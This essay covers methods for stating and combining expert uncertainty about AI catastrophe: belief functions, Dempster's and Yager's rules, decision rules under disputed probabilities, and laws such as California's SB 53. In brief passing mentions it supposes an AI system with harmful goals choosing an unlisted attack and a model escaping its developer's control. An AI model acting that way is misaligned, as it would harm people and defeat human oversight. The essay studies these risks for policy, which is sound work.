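Reliability also affects what officials can justify to others. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden was personally sure that a Syrian site was part of a weapons programme, but he told President Bush that he could report this only with low confidence because he could not find the other facilities such a programme would need. Bush decided not to attack the site. In a survey experiment by Friedman and Zeckhauser, each of the three parts separately influenced how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions.

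### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn wants experts on AI risk to state their ignorance as a number. He uses evidence theory, which, as Pichon (2025) recounts in *Introduction to belief functions*, grew out of work by Arthur Dempster in 1967 and Glenn Shafer in 1976. In Lohn's version, an expert divides a total of 1 between support for catastrophe (*C*), support against it (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), and writes the result as a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*]. Two numbers follow:

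Belief = *C*

Plausibility = 1 − *N* = *C* + *I*.

Belief is the support for the claim, and Plausibility is one minus the support against it. For the die with one star, two blanks and three hidden faces, the triplet for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so the Belief is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6.

Witness testimony shows most clearly how this differs from ordinary probability. If Mrs Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, her accusation gives 80% Belief in his guilt. The other 20% counts as ignorance, not as evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness can still be right. The Plausibility of his guilt is therefore 100%.

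Lohn suggests that officials keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Whatever is left over is ignorance. An analyst who doubts an expert can also reduce both kinds of support. If the expert's values for support for, support against and ignorance are [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, they become [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

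An expert who answers "25%" without being asked these questions might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], which puts both Belief and Plausibility at 25%. The same expert could also mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], where there is some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, so Plausibility is 100%. A policymaker could reasonably respond differently to each.

### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% confident in catastrophe and another 20%, and that the remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against it. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. To combine them, Lohn multiplies each part of one by each part of the other:

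- both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Of the two standard rules, Yager's adds the conflict to ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29, or 0.71, so that the total is 1 again. This gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance instead, the experts never conflict. Catastrophe then lacks support only when both experts are ignorant, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so Belief in catastrophe rises to 32%. Lohn also works out an intermediate case, in which the analyst considers both experts 30% reliable.

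| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, with each expert 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, with each expert 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2% because, when neither expert expresses any ignorance, it gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem with a starting probability of 50%. Both estimates are below 50%, so each counts as evidence against catastrophe. But if both experts had started at 1% and separate evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, each would have found strong evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem would combine their findings into a probability of about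 81%. Combining the two estimates sensibly therefore requires knowing where the experts started.

Discarding conflict can also give absurd results. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so Dempster's rule treats it as certain. Yager's rule instead assigns nearly all the weight to ignorance, which is more sensible when the doctors disagree so strongly. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can lead to strange and varied results and that no rule is always best.

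Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Suppose ten people read the same article, and each reports 15% support for catastrophe and 85% ignorance. Combining their reports as if they were independent gives a Belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. This matters for AI because many experts know the same arguments and the same few experiments.

When experts interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results to add up to 1. The 15% and 20% then combine to about 17%, whether the remainder is evidence against catastrophe or ignorance. Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* proposes a different rule for such cases, which minimizes conflict. An analyst still has to judge how much evidence the experts share, and most experts will share some.

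### Whether equal Belief could lie behind 0.1% and 25%

In the study of concerned and sceptical forecasters, the initial median probabilities of an AI catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could nevertheless have had the same Belief. He converts a triplet into a probability by leaving out ignorance:

*p* = *C*/(*C* + *N*).

If the sceptics' triplet was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], their probability is 0.0005/0.5, or 0.1%. If the concerned group's was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], theirs is 0.0005/0.002, or 25%. Both groups have a Belief of 0.05%, so they would agree about the case for catastrophe. They would disagree about the case against it, which is why Plausibility is about 50% for the sceptics and almost 100% for the concerned group.

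Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility. The groups probably did differ in Belief, since the concerned group found it persuasive that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned forecasters were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. This suggests that the groups handled ignorance differently too, but nobody asked them the questions needed to measure the difference.

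The conversion itself is open to doubt. In another of Lohn's examples, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], leaving out the ignorance gives 0.001/0.004, or 25%, while splitting it evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. The same two methods gave 1/3 and 42% for the die, which are fairly close because you have seen half the faces. When ignorance is 99.6% of the total, the answer depends almost entirely on the method.

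Leaving out ignorance means assuming that the missing evidence would resemble the little the expert has. Splitting the ignorance evenly among the outcomes avoids that assumption, but the result depends on how you list the outcomes. With three outcomes (catastrophe, a smaller disaster and no harm), an even split would give catastrophe about a third.

Splitting would also shrink the difference between the groups from 250-fold to twofold, because the sceptics' triplet would give 25% and the concerned group's 50%. Equal Belief can therefore explain the published figures only if the forecasters left their ignorance out of their answers.

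### Pearl's criticism

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), the computer scientist Judea Pearl objected that Belief is the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, which can be very different from the probability that the claim is true.

In Pearl's example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter correctly guesses which by tossing a coin. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, but his Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the sandwich is unknown. If Paul learns that the sandwich is ham, his Belief rises to 50%, because heads would then guarantee a win. Learning that it is turkey would also raise his Belief to 50%. Paul knows in advance that either answer will raise his Belief, yet it stays at zero until he hears one.

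A person who acts on Belief could therefore pay for useless information. For example, a government that will restrict AI only if its Belief in catastrophe exceeds 10% might pay for a study even though it knows that every possible result would raise its Belief above 10%. It could have restricted AI immediately, without the study.

Pearl also showed that the gap between Belief and Plausibility does not reliably measure ignorance. In one example, one of three prisoners will be executed, and each has a 1/3 chance. The first asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be released, and the guard names the second. The first prisoner's chance of execution now depends on how the guard chooses whom to name when both of the others will be released. Nobody knows this, so the chance could be anything from 0 to 1/2, yet Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 1/2. In a message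 to other researchers, Pearl (1999) warned that a model missing an important fact can in this way give the false impression that the fact is known.

Shafer (1992), in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, pointed out that a Bayesian prisoner who knows nothing about the guard's habits can't make a good argument either. Shafer sees both methods as ways of comparing evidence with a simple standard case, which in evidence theory is testimony from a partly reliable witness. This is a good defence where the comparison fits, but it fits AI forecasts poorly because a forecaster hasn't observed the event in question, as a witness to a crime has.

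Pearl did find one use for the method. When people say "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure", they usually want to raise the listener's confidence. He would treat the 20% as evidence that is 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25, times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The listener then uses it to update an ordinary probability. Interpreted this way, the 32% Belief in the table would raise a listener's probability of catastrophe from 1% to only about 1.5%. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would leave almost any listener's probability where it was, which seems right for an expert who admits to knowing almost nothing.

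The two extra questions are therefore easier to defend than the arithmetic that follows them. But as Lohn says, the answers are also attempts to quantify something nobody knows, and experts have had less practice at giving them than at giving probabilities. The answers are also harder to check, because an expert who always gives a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 100% can never be wrong. Under total ignorance, the claim that AI will prevent a catastrophe is also just as plausible as the claim that it will cause one.

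### How far a probability could move

Bayesians can express ignorance without a second kind of number. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that analysts give one probability and say how far new information might shift it. Philosophers call a probability resilient if new evidence would hardly change it.

Suppose both advisers say 25%, and the government could pay for a year of research. The first adviser expects the research to move the estimate to 24% or 26%. The second sees a 25% chance that it will rise to 70% and a 75% chance that it will fall to 10%. The second adviser's average is still 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 10% = 25%. The average must equal the current estimate, because an adviser who expected the estimate to rise on average should already have raised it. This rule also prevents the sandwich problem, since the possible results can't all push a probability in the same direction.

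The second adviser's answer is more useful than a triplet to a government that can wait, because it helps show whether the research is worth its cost. The next section covers how to choose when only a range is available.

However, responsiveness also depends on what people can find out in the time they have, so it does not measure the quality of the existing evidence. The concerned and sceptical forecasters' estimates were resilient in the short run because little decisive evidence was due by 2030, not because the forecasters already had plenty. An adviser who reports that a 25% estimate is unlikely to change by 2030 should therefore also say whether it comes from data or judgement.

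### Dark speculation

All these methods need a claim that people can attach numbers to, such as "AI causes human extinction by 2100". A government that wants to prepare for AI disasters also needs to know what could happen and how much damage it would do. Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the possible harms, and they propose a way to keep lengthening the list. In their method, "dark speculation", one group writes detailed disaster scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how likely and how costly each one is.

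American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A federal programme asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and the wind carried radioactive caesium about ten kilometres. No such attack had ever happened. The instructions gave the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so insurers could work out which customers would be affected.

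Carpenter and colleagues sketch a similar scenario for AI. A terrorist uses an AI system to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces it in a laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars. 5,000 people ride in those cars before the subway shuts down. The underwriters estimate the probability of such an attack over a given period and the loss it would cause. They also keep updating their estimates for past disasters. The organisation in charge combines all the estimates, publishes them with the scenario and commissions the next one.

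Keeping the groups apart lets the underwriters decide that a frightening story is very unlikely. The writers should also include a point where someone could have prevented the disaster. In the subway scenario, a warning about the terrorist's questions to the AI system could lead the security services to check laboratories for the ingredients.

Underwriters need a probability for all attacks of a given kind, because the exact scenario, such as a bomb at one corner at one minute, has practically no chance of happening. Somebody has to decide which attacks belong to each kind. If two kinds overlap, adding their probabilities counts some attacks twice.

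In the mathematical model, disasters of each kind happen at random at a constant average rate λ and cause an average loss ξ, so the expected yearly loss is λξ. Suppose the underwriters imagine two disasters (the numbers are invented). One has a 1 in 100 chance per year and would cost $50 billion, and the other has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would cost $2 trillion. The expected yearly losses are $0.5 billion and $2 billion, for a total of $2.5 billion. An analyst who doesn't speculate might still think of each disaster with some probability π. If π is 20%, the analyst will count only $0.5 billion on average, which is too low by (1 − π) × $2.5 billion, or $2 billion.

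"Too low" here means lower than the underwriters' estimate, which could itself be wrong. If they overestimated the probability of the $2 trillion disaster tenfold, the true total would be $0.7 billion, and the analyst who didn't speculate would be much closer to it. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses, but assume that these average out to zero. They also discuss exaggerated fears, and rely on the underwriters to be sceptical enough to correct them. The model therefore can't show that speculation makes estimates more accurate, because that depends on how good the underwriters are.

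Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other assumptions are also doubtful. The model treats disasters as independent of one another, but attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new method, and damage to a power grid can spread to banks and transport. It also treats each round of speculation as independent, and leaves out anything writers and underwriters learn from working together. Finally, it assumes that policymakers are neutral about risk, so that a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $2 trillion is as bad as a certain loss of $2 billion.

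Nobody has yet run the whole cycle for AI. The terrorism exercise is only a partial precedent, because insurers mainly supply loss figures for it. It provides little evidence that underwriters can judge the *probability* of something that has never happened. That task is harder, and the AI estimates would depend on it.

No one has shown how to measure what is still missing from the list, either. One option would be to borrow a method biologists use to count animals. If two teams independently wrote 50 scenarios each and 10 appeared on both lists, there might be about 250 such scenarios in total (50 × 50/10). The estimate would be too low if the teams had read the same novels and reports, because their lists would overlap more. It also could not include disasters that neither team was able to imagine.

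Publishing the scenarios is also risky. Terrorists could learn from them, and an AI system with harmful goals could choose an attack that nobody had written down. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make it harder for people to share and combine what they know.

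## Choosing a policy when the probability is disputed

Officials who must decide about AI this year cannot wait for forecasters to agree. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit of money and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units. If the chance is *p* without the measure, the measure reduces the expected loss by 500*p*. This exceeds the measure's cost if *p* is above 1/500, or 0.2%.

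Published forecasts of AI catastrophe fall on both sides of that threshold. The median was 0.1% among sceptical forecasters, 0.38% among superforecasters and 25% among concerned forecasters. The questions differed slightly, but here all three medians are treated as the probability of the same loss. Each total below is the cost of the measure plus the expected loss that remains.

| Estimate | Total without the measure | Total with the measure | Cheaper option |
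|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.5 | No measure |
| 0.38% | 3.8 | 2.9 | Measure |
| 25% | 250 | 126 | Measure |

The estimates of the superforecasters and the concerned group differ by a factor of 66, but officials can ignore that dispute because the measure is worth adopting on either estimate. Their decision depends on whether the probability is 0.1% or 0.38%, a much smaller difference.

### Averaging and acting

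A Bayesian government gives each estimate a weight and acts on the weighted average. With equal weights the average is 8.5%, so the measure prevents an expected loss of about 42 units at a cost of 1.

Averaging can justify the measure even if the pessimists' estimate gets very little weight. If the only candidates are 0.1% and 25%, the average passes 0.2% once the higher estimate has a weight of 1 in 249. A government that declines the measure is acting as if it were more than 99.6% sure that the concerned group is wrong. The best argument for averaging is that such confidence is hard to justify. But the weights have no more data behind them than the estimates do, and a small weight on one alarming number can determine the result.

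The weakness becomes serious when the stakes are enormous. Suppose someone claims a one in a billion chance of losing 10 trillion units, perhaps by counting everyone who might ever live. Halving that chance would be worth 5,000 units, forty times as much as halving a 25% chance of losing 1,000. If the claimed loss were ten times larger, halving the chance would be worth ten times as much. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. Weitzman's dismal theorem has the same problem.

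One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as 1 in 100,000. But a 0.1% risk could consist of 1,000 separate routes, each with a one in a million chance, and a government that applied the cutoff to each route would ignore them all. It would also ignore a collider whose risk bound allowed 120 expected deaths. The other remedy is to cap the size of the loss, but then the answer depends on the cap. I know of no fully satisfactory fix, but we can decide on the measure without one, since even the sceptics' estimate is 1 in 1,000 and the loss is limited.

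### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculated how much a society should spend if it cared only about people already alive. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

Jones assumes a single 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, half of which money could remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If *s* is the share of GDP that society spends each year, the remaining risk is

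1% × (0.5 + 0.5 e^(−6.9*s*)).

Each extra dollar spent removes less risk than the one before, and it hurts more because people have less left to consume. The best balance is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

| Change to the assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0% |
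| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In 33.1% of them it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

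Putting the three forecasts into Jones's formula gives zero for 0.1%, about 5% of GDP for 0.38% and about 48% for 25%. These results treat the whole risk as falling within ten years, although the forecasts run to 2100. The result therefore still depends on the disputed probability. In the random runs, Jones drew the risk evenly between 0 and 2%, so only one run in twenty used a figure as low as the sceptics' 0.1%, and none came near the concerned group's 25%.

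The assumptions about what money can achieve are weaker still, because nobody has observed safety spending reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. In the United States, 15.8% of GDP would be more than $4 trillion a year, and safety researchers probably couldn't find useful ways to spend it. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when the country gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, but admits there is little reason to think that amount was right. A more modest conclusion still holds, which is that someone who accepts a risk near 1% and thinks money can reduce it appreciably can justify spending a great deal without counting future generations.

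### Rules that do without weights

People who think nobody can justify the weights have proposed other rules. Under maximin, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Without the measure, the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000. With it, the catastrophe may still happen, and the loss is then 1,001. Strict maximin therefore rules out the measure, even if it would cut the chance of catastrophe from 25% to one in a billion.

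Officials could instead compare the worst *expected* totals in the first table, which are 250 without the measure and 126 with it. They would then buy the measure and pay up to 125 units for it. Under this rule, the most pessimistic forecast they consider determines the decision. If one forecaster puts the probability at 90%, the highest acceptable price rises to 450, however many others disagree.

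The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, was reasonable only under special conditions. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) lists the three conditions: you cannot assign reliable probabilities, you care little about what you could gain beyond the safe option, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks better.

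Most policy choices fail the middle condition, because precautions are expensive or require giving up something valuable. Governments also can't afford to take precautions against everything. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, a government that spends 1 unit on each of 1,000 hazards of unknown probability has spent as much as one catastrophe would cost. Sunstein points out that it might then have nothing left for dangers it knows are 90% likely.

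Under minimax regret, you choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between your result and the best result you could have had if you had known the truth. Buying the measure leads to a regret of at most 0.5, which occurs if the sceptics are right. Declining it could lead to a regret of 124, so under this rule the government buys it.

This seems sensible, but an option that nobody chooses can change the answer. Suppose officials could also speed up AI development, which would gain 150 units if the sceptics are right and 100 if the superforecasters are, and lose 400 if the concerned group is. The regrets become:

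| Option | If 0.1% is right | If 0.38% is right | If 25% is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 151 | 103.8 | 124 | 151 |
| Measure | 151.5 | 102.9 | 0 | 151.5 |
| Speed up | 0 | 0 | 274 | 274 |

The government now does nothing. Speeding up came last, but merely having it on the list reversed the choice between the other two.

Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-range planning, is more a procedure than a rule. Analysts test each plan under many combinations of assumptions, look for the ones that make it fail, and try to improve the plan. Here they might vary how well the measure works. If the probability of catastrophe is 25%, the measure is worthwhile if it removes just 0.4% of the risk. At 0.38%, it has to remove 26%, and at 0.1% it could at best break even by removing all of it. Officials who lean towards the superforecasters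 would learn that they should study whether the measure works before they argue further about the probability.

The procedure still depends on which futures the analysts include and what they count as failure. If they drop the 25% estimate, the measure's greatest advantage shrinks from 124 units to 0.9. If two plans fail in different futures, officials have to decide which future worries them more, so they are weighting the futures again.

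### A measure with a risk of its own

Restricting AI at home might let a less careful developer abroad take the lead, or delay a system that would have stopped a pandemic. Suppose the measure itself has a 0.5% chance of causing a separate loss of 1,000 units. That adds 5 units to its expected cost and raises the break-even probability from 0.2% to 1.2%. The concerned group would still adopt the measure, but the superforecasters no longer would.

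Suppose people also dispute the side risk, with estimates from zero to 20%. On the most pessimistic figures, the expected total is 1 + 125 + 200 = 326 with the measure and 250 without it, so a government that compares worst expected totals declines the measure. Minimax regret leads to the same choice, because the maximum regret is 200.5 from buying and 124 from declining. If the highest estimate of the side risk were 10%, both rules would favour buying. The decision therefore depends on the highest estimate of the side risk, which people have probably studied even less than the original risk.

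Sunstein argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on every side, so taking precautions against all of them would mean forbidding every step, "including no step at all". In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) adds that new technologies sometimes bring "miracles", which are unlikely but enormous benefits. A rule that considers only worst cases ignores these benefits.

Sunstein calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but he defends precaution in some cases. Economists often object that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. They imagine a person who turns down a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a 0.0001% chance of disaster. Sunstein replies that this example includes probabilities, which officials lack under Knightian uncertainty. Officials can often still say how much worse one worst case is than another, and what they would give up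 to avoid it. If one is far worse than the other and avoiding it requires only a modest sacrifice, strong precautions are reasonable.

A regulator can sometimes adopt a rule knowing only the range of its benefits, without any probabilities. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The measure in the example just misses this test, since it costs 1 unit and its benefit ranges from 0.5 to 125. If it cost 0.4, even the sceptics would support it.

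### Cowen and the safe uncertainty fallacy

Cowen, by contrast, concludes from this ignorance that "we should take the plunge". In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), he argues that nobody foresaw where the printing press or fossil fuels would lead, and that nobody can foresee where AI will. "Radical agnosticism is the correct response", he writes, and he considers every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction. He thinks people who keep arguing about such a future talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how it might survive.

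In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander replied that it is a fallacy to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, we would be radically uncertain about what would happen, and nobody would find that reassuring. We could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill us, but this wouldn't make the chance that they will kill us 1%, because we have no reason to think the items are equally likely.

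Past cases don't support the argument either, because people can choose ones that point to opposite conclusions. One person can cite roughly a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, all of which humanity survived, while another can cite roughly a dozen human-like species that each gave rise to a more intelligent successor, which wiped them out. Alexander estimates a 33% chance of extinction from AI and asks what probability Cowen means by calling it a "distant possibility". The number matters for the measure because 0.1% and 1% could both be called distant but lead to opposite decisions.

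Alexander is less convincing when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Like any answer that divides probability equally among the possible outcomes, this one depends on how you list them. Sunstein calls the principle behind such equal divisions "essentially arbitrary".

Cowen also has arguments that don't depend on the fallacy. He thinks the calm of recent decades is ending whatever anyone does, so "no change" is not among the options. He expects great benefits from AI, sees no prospect of international cooperation, and fears that if America waits, China will build the systems instead. He also supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it. His predictions bear on what a restriction would achieve, so they can be added to the example. If foreign developers would carry on regardless, a restriction might remove only 5%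 of the risk instead of half, and the break-even probability would rise from 0.2% to 2%. That would give the superforecasters a respectable reason to oppose the restriction, but it would not give the concerned group one. However, this reason depends on predictions about China and diplomacy, which someone who professes radical agnosticism ought to hold only tentatively.

### Reasons the public can examine

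Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restricting people's freedom because of a forecast applies to all of these calculations. The 1 unit may fall mostly on a few people, such as developers who build on AI models that anyone can download. If the government bans such models and justifies the ban by saying that some forecasters put the probability at 25%, it has given those developers nothing they can check. The demand for better reasons is strongest in cases like this, where the state uses force and the burden is uneven.

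They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". For instance, fixing flaws in the software that runs hospitals would help against human criminals whether or not AI ever becomes dangerous. If the measure brings other benefits worth 0.6 units, its net cost falls to 0.4, the break-even probability falls to 0.08%, and all three groups would support it. If those benefits were worth more than 1 unit, the measure would be worthwhile at any probability.

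Choosing only policies that everyone can accept is a bet that the danger is small. If the concerned group is right, a measure that pays for itself but removes only 5% of the risk leaves an expected loss of 237.5 units, while halving the risk leaves 125.

A second difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof only on people who want restrictions. The people whom a dangerous system would harm have not agreed to the risk, and they could equally ask its developer for reasons they can examine. This supports requiring developers to show their evidence, though it doesn't justify a ban based on a forecast. Such a requirement burdens developers far less than a ban would, and it can be defended without agreeing on a probability.

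### The value of waiting

An unsure government can also postpone the decision while it learns more. Sunstein quotes guidance, which US agencies followed until 2023, to consider deferring a rule when data were lacking. The guidance also said that delay has drawbacks. If the harm is irreversible, a government that waits too long cannot undo it.

Return to the original measure, without side effects, and suppose that a year of free research would show whether 0.1% or 25% is right. If the answer is 0.1%, waiting saves 0.5 units, because the government avoids a measure that costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of 0.5. If the answer is 25%, the government buys the measure a year late. Spread evenly over about 75 years, a 25% risk is a third of 1% per year, so a year without protection costs about 1.7 units. If *w* is the weight on the higher estimate, waiting is better when

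0.5 × (1 − *w*) > 1.7*w*,

which means when *w* is below about 23%. A government that had to choose now or never would buy the measure at any weight above 0.4%. Over the wide range between those two figures, it should wait.

That conclusion depends on two generous assumptions, the first being that the danger is spread evenly over time. If half of the 25% risk fell in the coming year, a year's delay would lose 62.5 units, and waiting would be right only for a weight below 0.8%. People who fear a takeover within a few years therefore consider waiting for data a very bad bet.

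The other assumption is that research will settle the question. The concerned and sceptical forecasters expected little evidence by 2030 that would bring their views closer. If a year of research has only a 10% chance of being decisive, and the danger is again spread evenly, waiting makes sense only for weights below about 3%.

Waiting has value here because the government cannot get its 1 unit back. If it could pay for the measure year by year and stop at any time, it could start now and cancel when the research came in, and the threshold would return to 0.4%. Officials therefore have a strong reason to prefer measures they can reverse, such as a temporary limit or a rule that expires unless lawmakers renew it, over a ban that drives researchers abroad and is harder to undo.

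### What governments have written into law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is an attempt to produce better evidence instead of waiting for it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which making rules too early may lock in bad policies but waiting too long may leave people exposed. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose information that officials can use in later decisions.

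California's law on catastrophic AI risk applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

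These thresholds specify how large the harm must be, at a level far below human extinction, but not how probable. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and a developer who puts the probability at 0.1% could argue that it is neither. New York's RAISE Act, while still a bill, used a narrower test. The harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, and a harm with a 0.38% chance is not probable, even if it is foreseeable.

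Disclosure costs little enough to pass most of the tests above. At a cost of 0.05 units, it would be worthwhile even on the sceptics' estimate if it removed 5% of the risk. But it may be too weak for the concerned group. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on stronger steps, including compulsory independent checks and a way to shut models down.

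The European Union's Code of Practice calls on developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk modelling and risk estimation with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. A company could build a model like the ones for ransomware or just describe the risk in words, and a regulator would struggle to show that either failed to meet the standard.

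National risk registers start from a worst case. For each danger, British officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they still consider plausible, and ask hospitals, councils and emergency services to prepare for it. They also place its likelihood in one of five bands. In the 2023 edition of the National Risk Register, the lowest band was below 0.2% and the highest was above 25%, over two or five years.

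Planning for a "reasonable worst case" resembles maximin, but it still depends on probability, because officials have to decide which scenarios are too unlikely to include. Gardiner's precautionary principle also depends on probability, since it covers only "realistic" threats, and Sunstein remarks that anyone who can dismiss a threat as unrealistic already knows something about its probability. Officials can use past records to decide which flood and epidemic scenarios to include. The UK's 2023 National Risk Register discussed AI as a long-term "chronic" risk and did not rate its likelihood.
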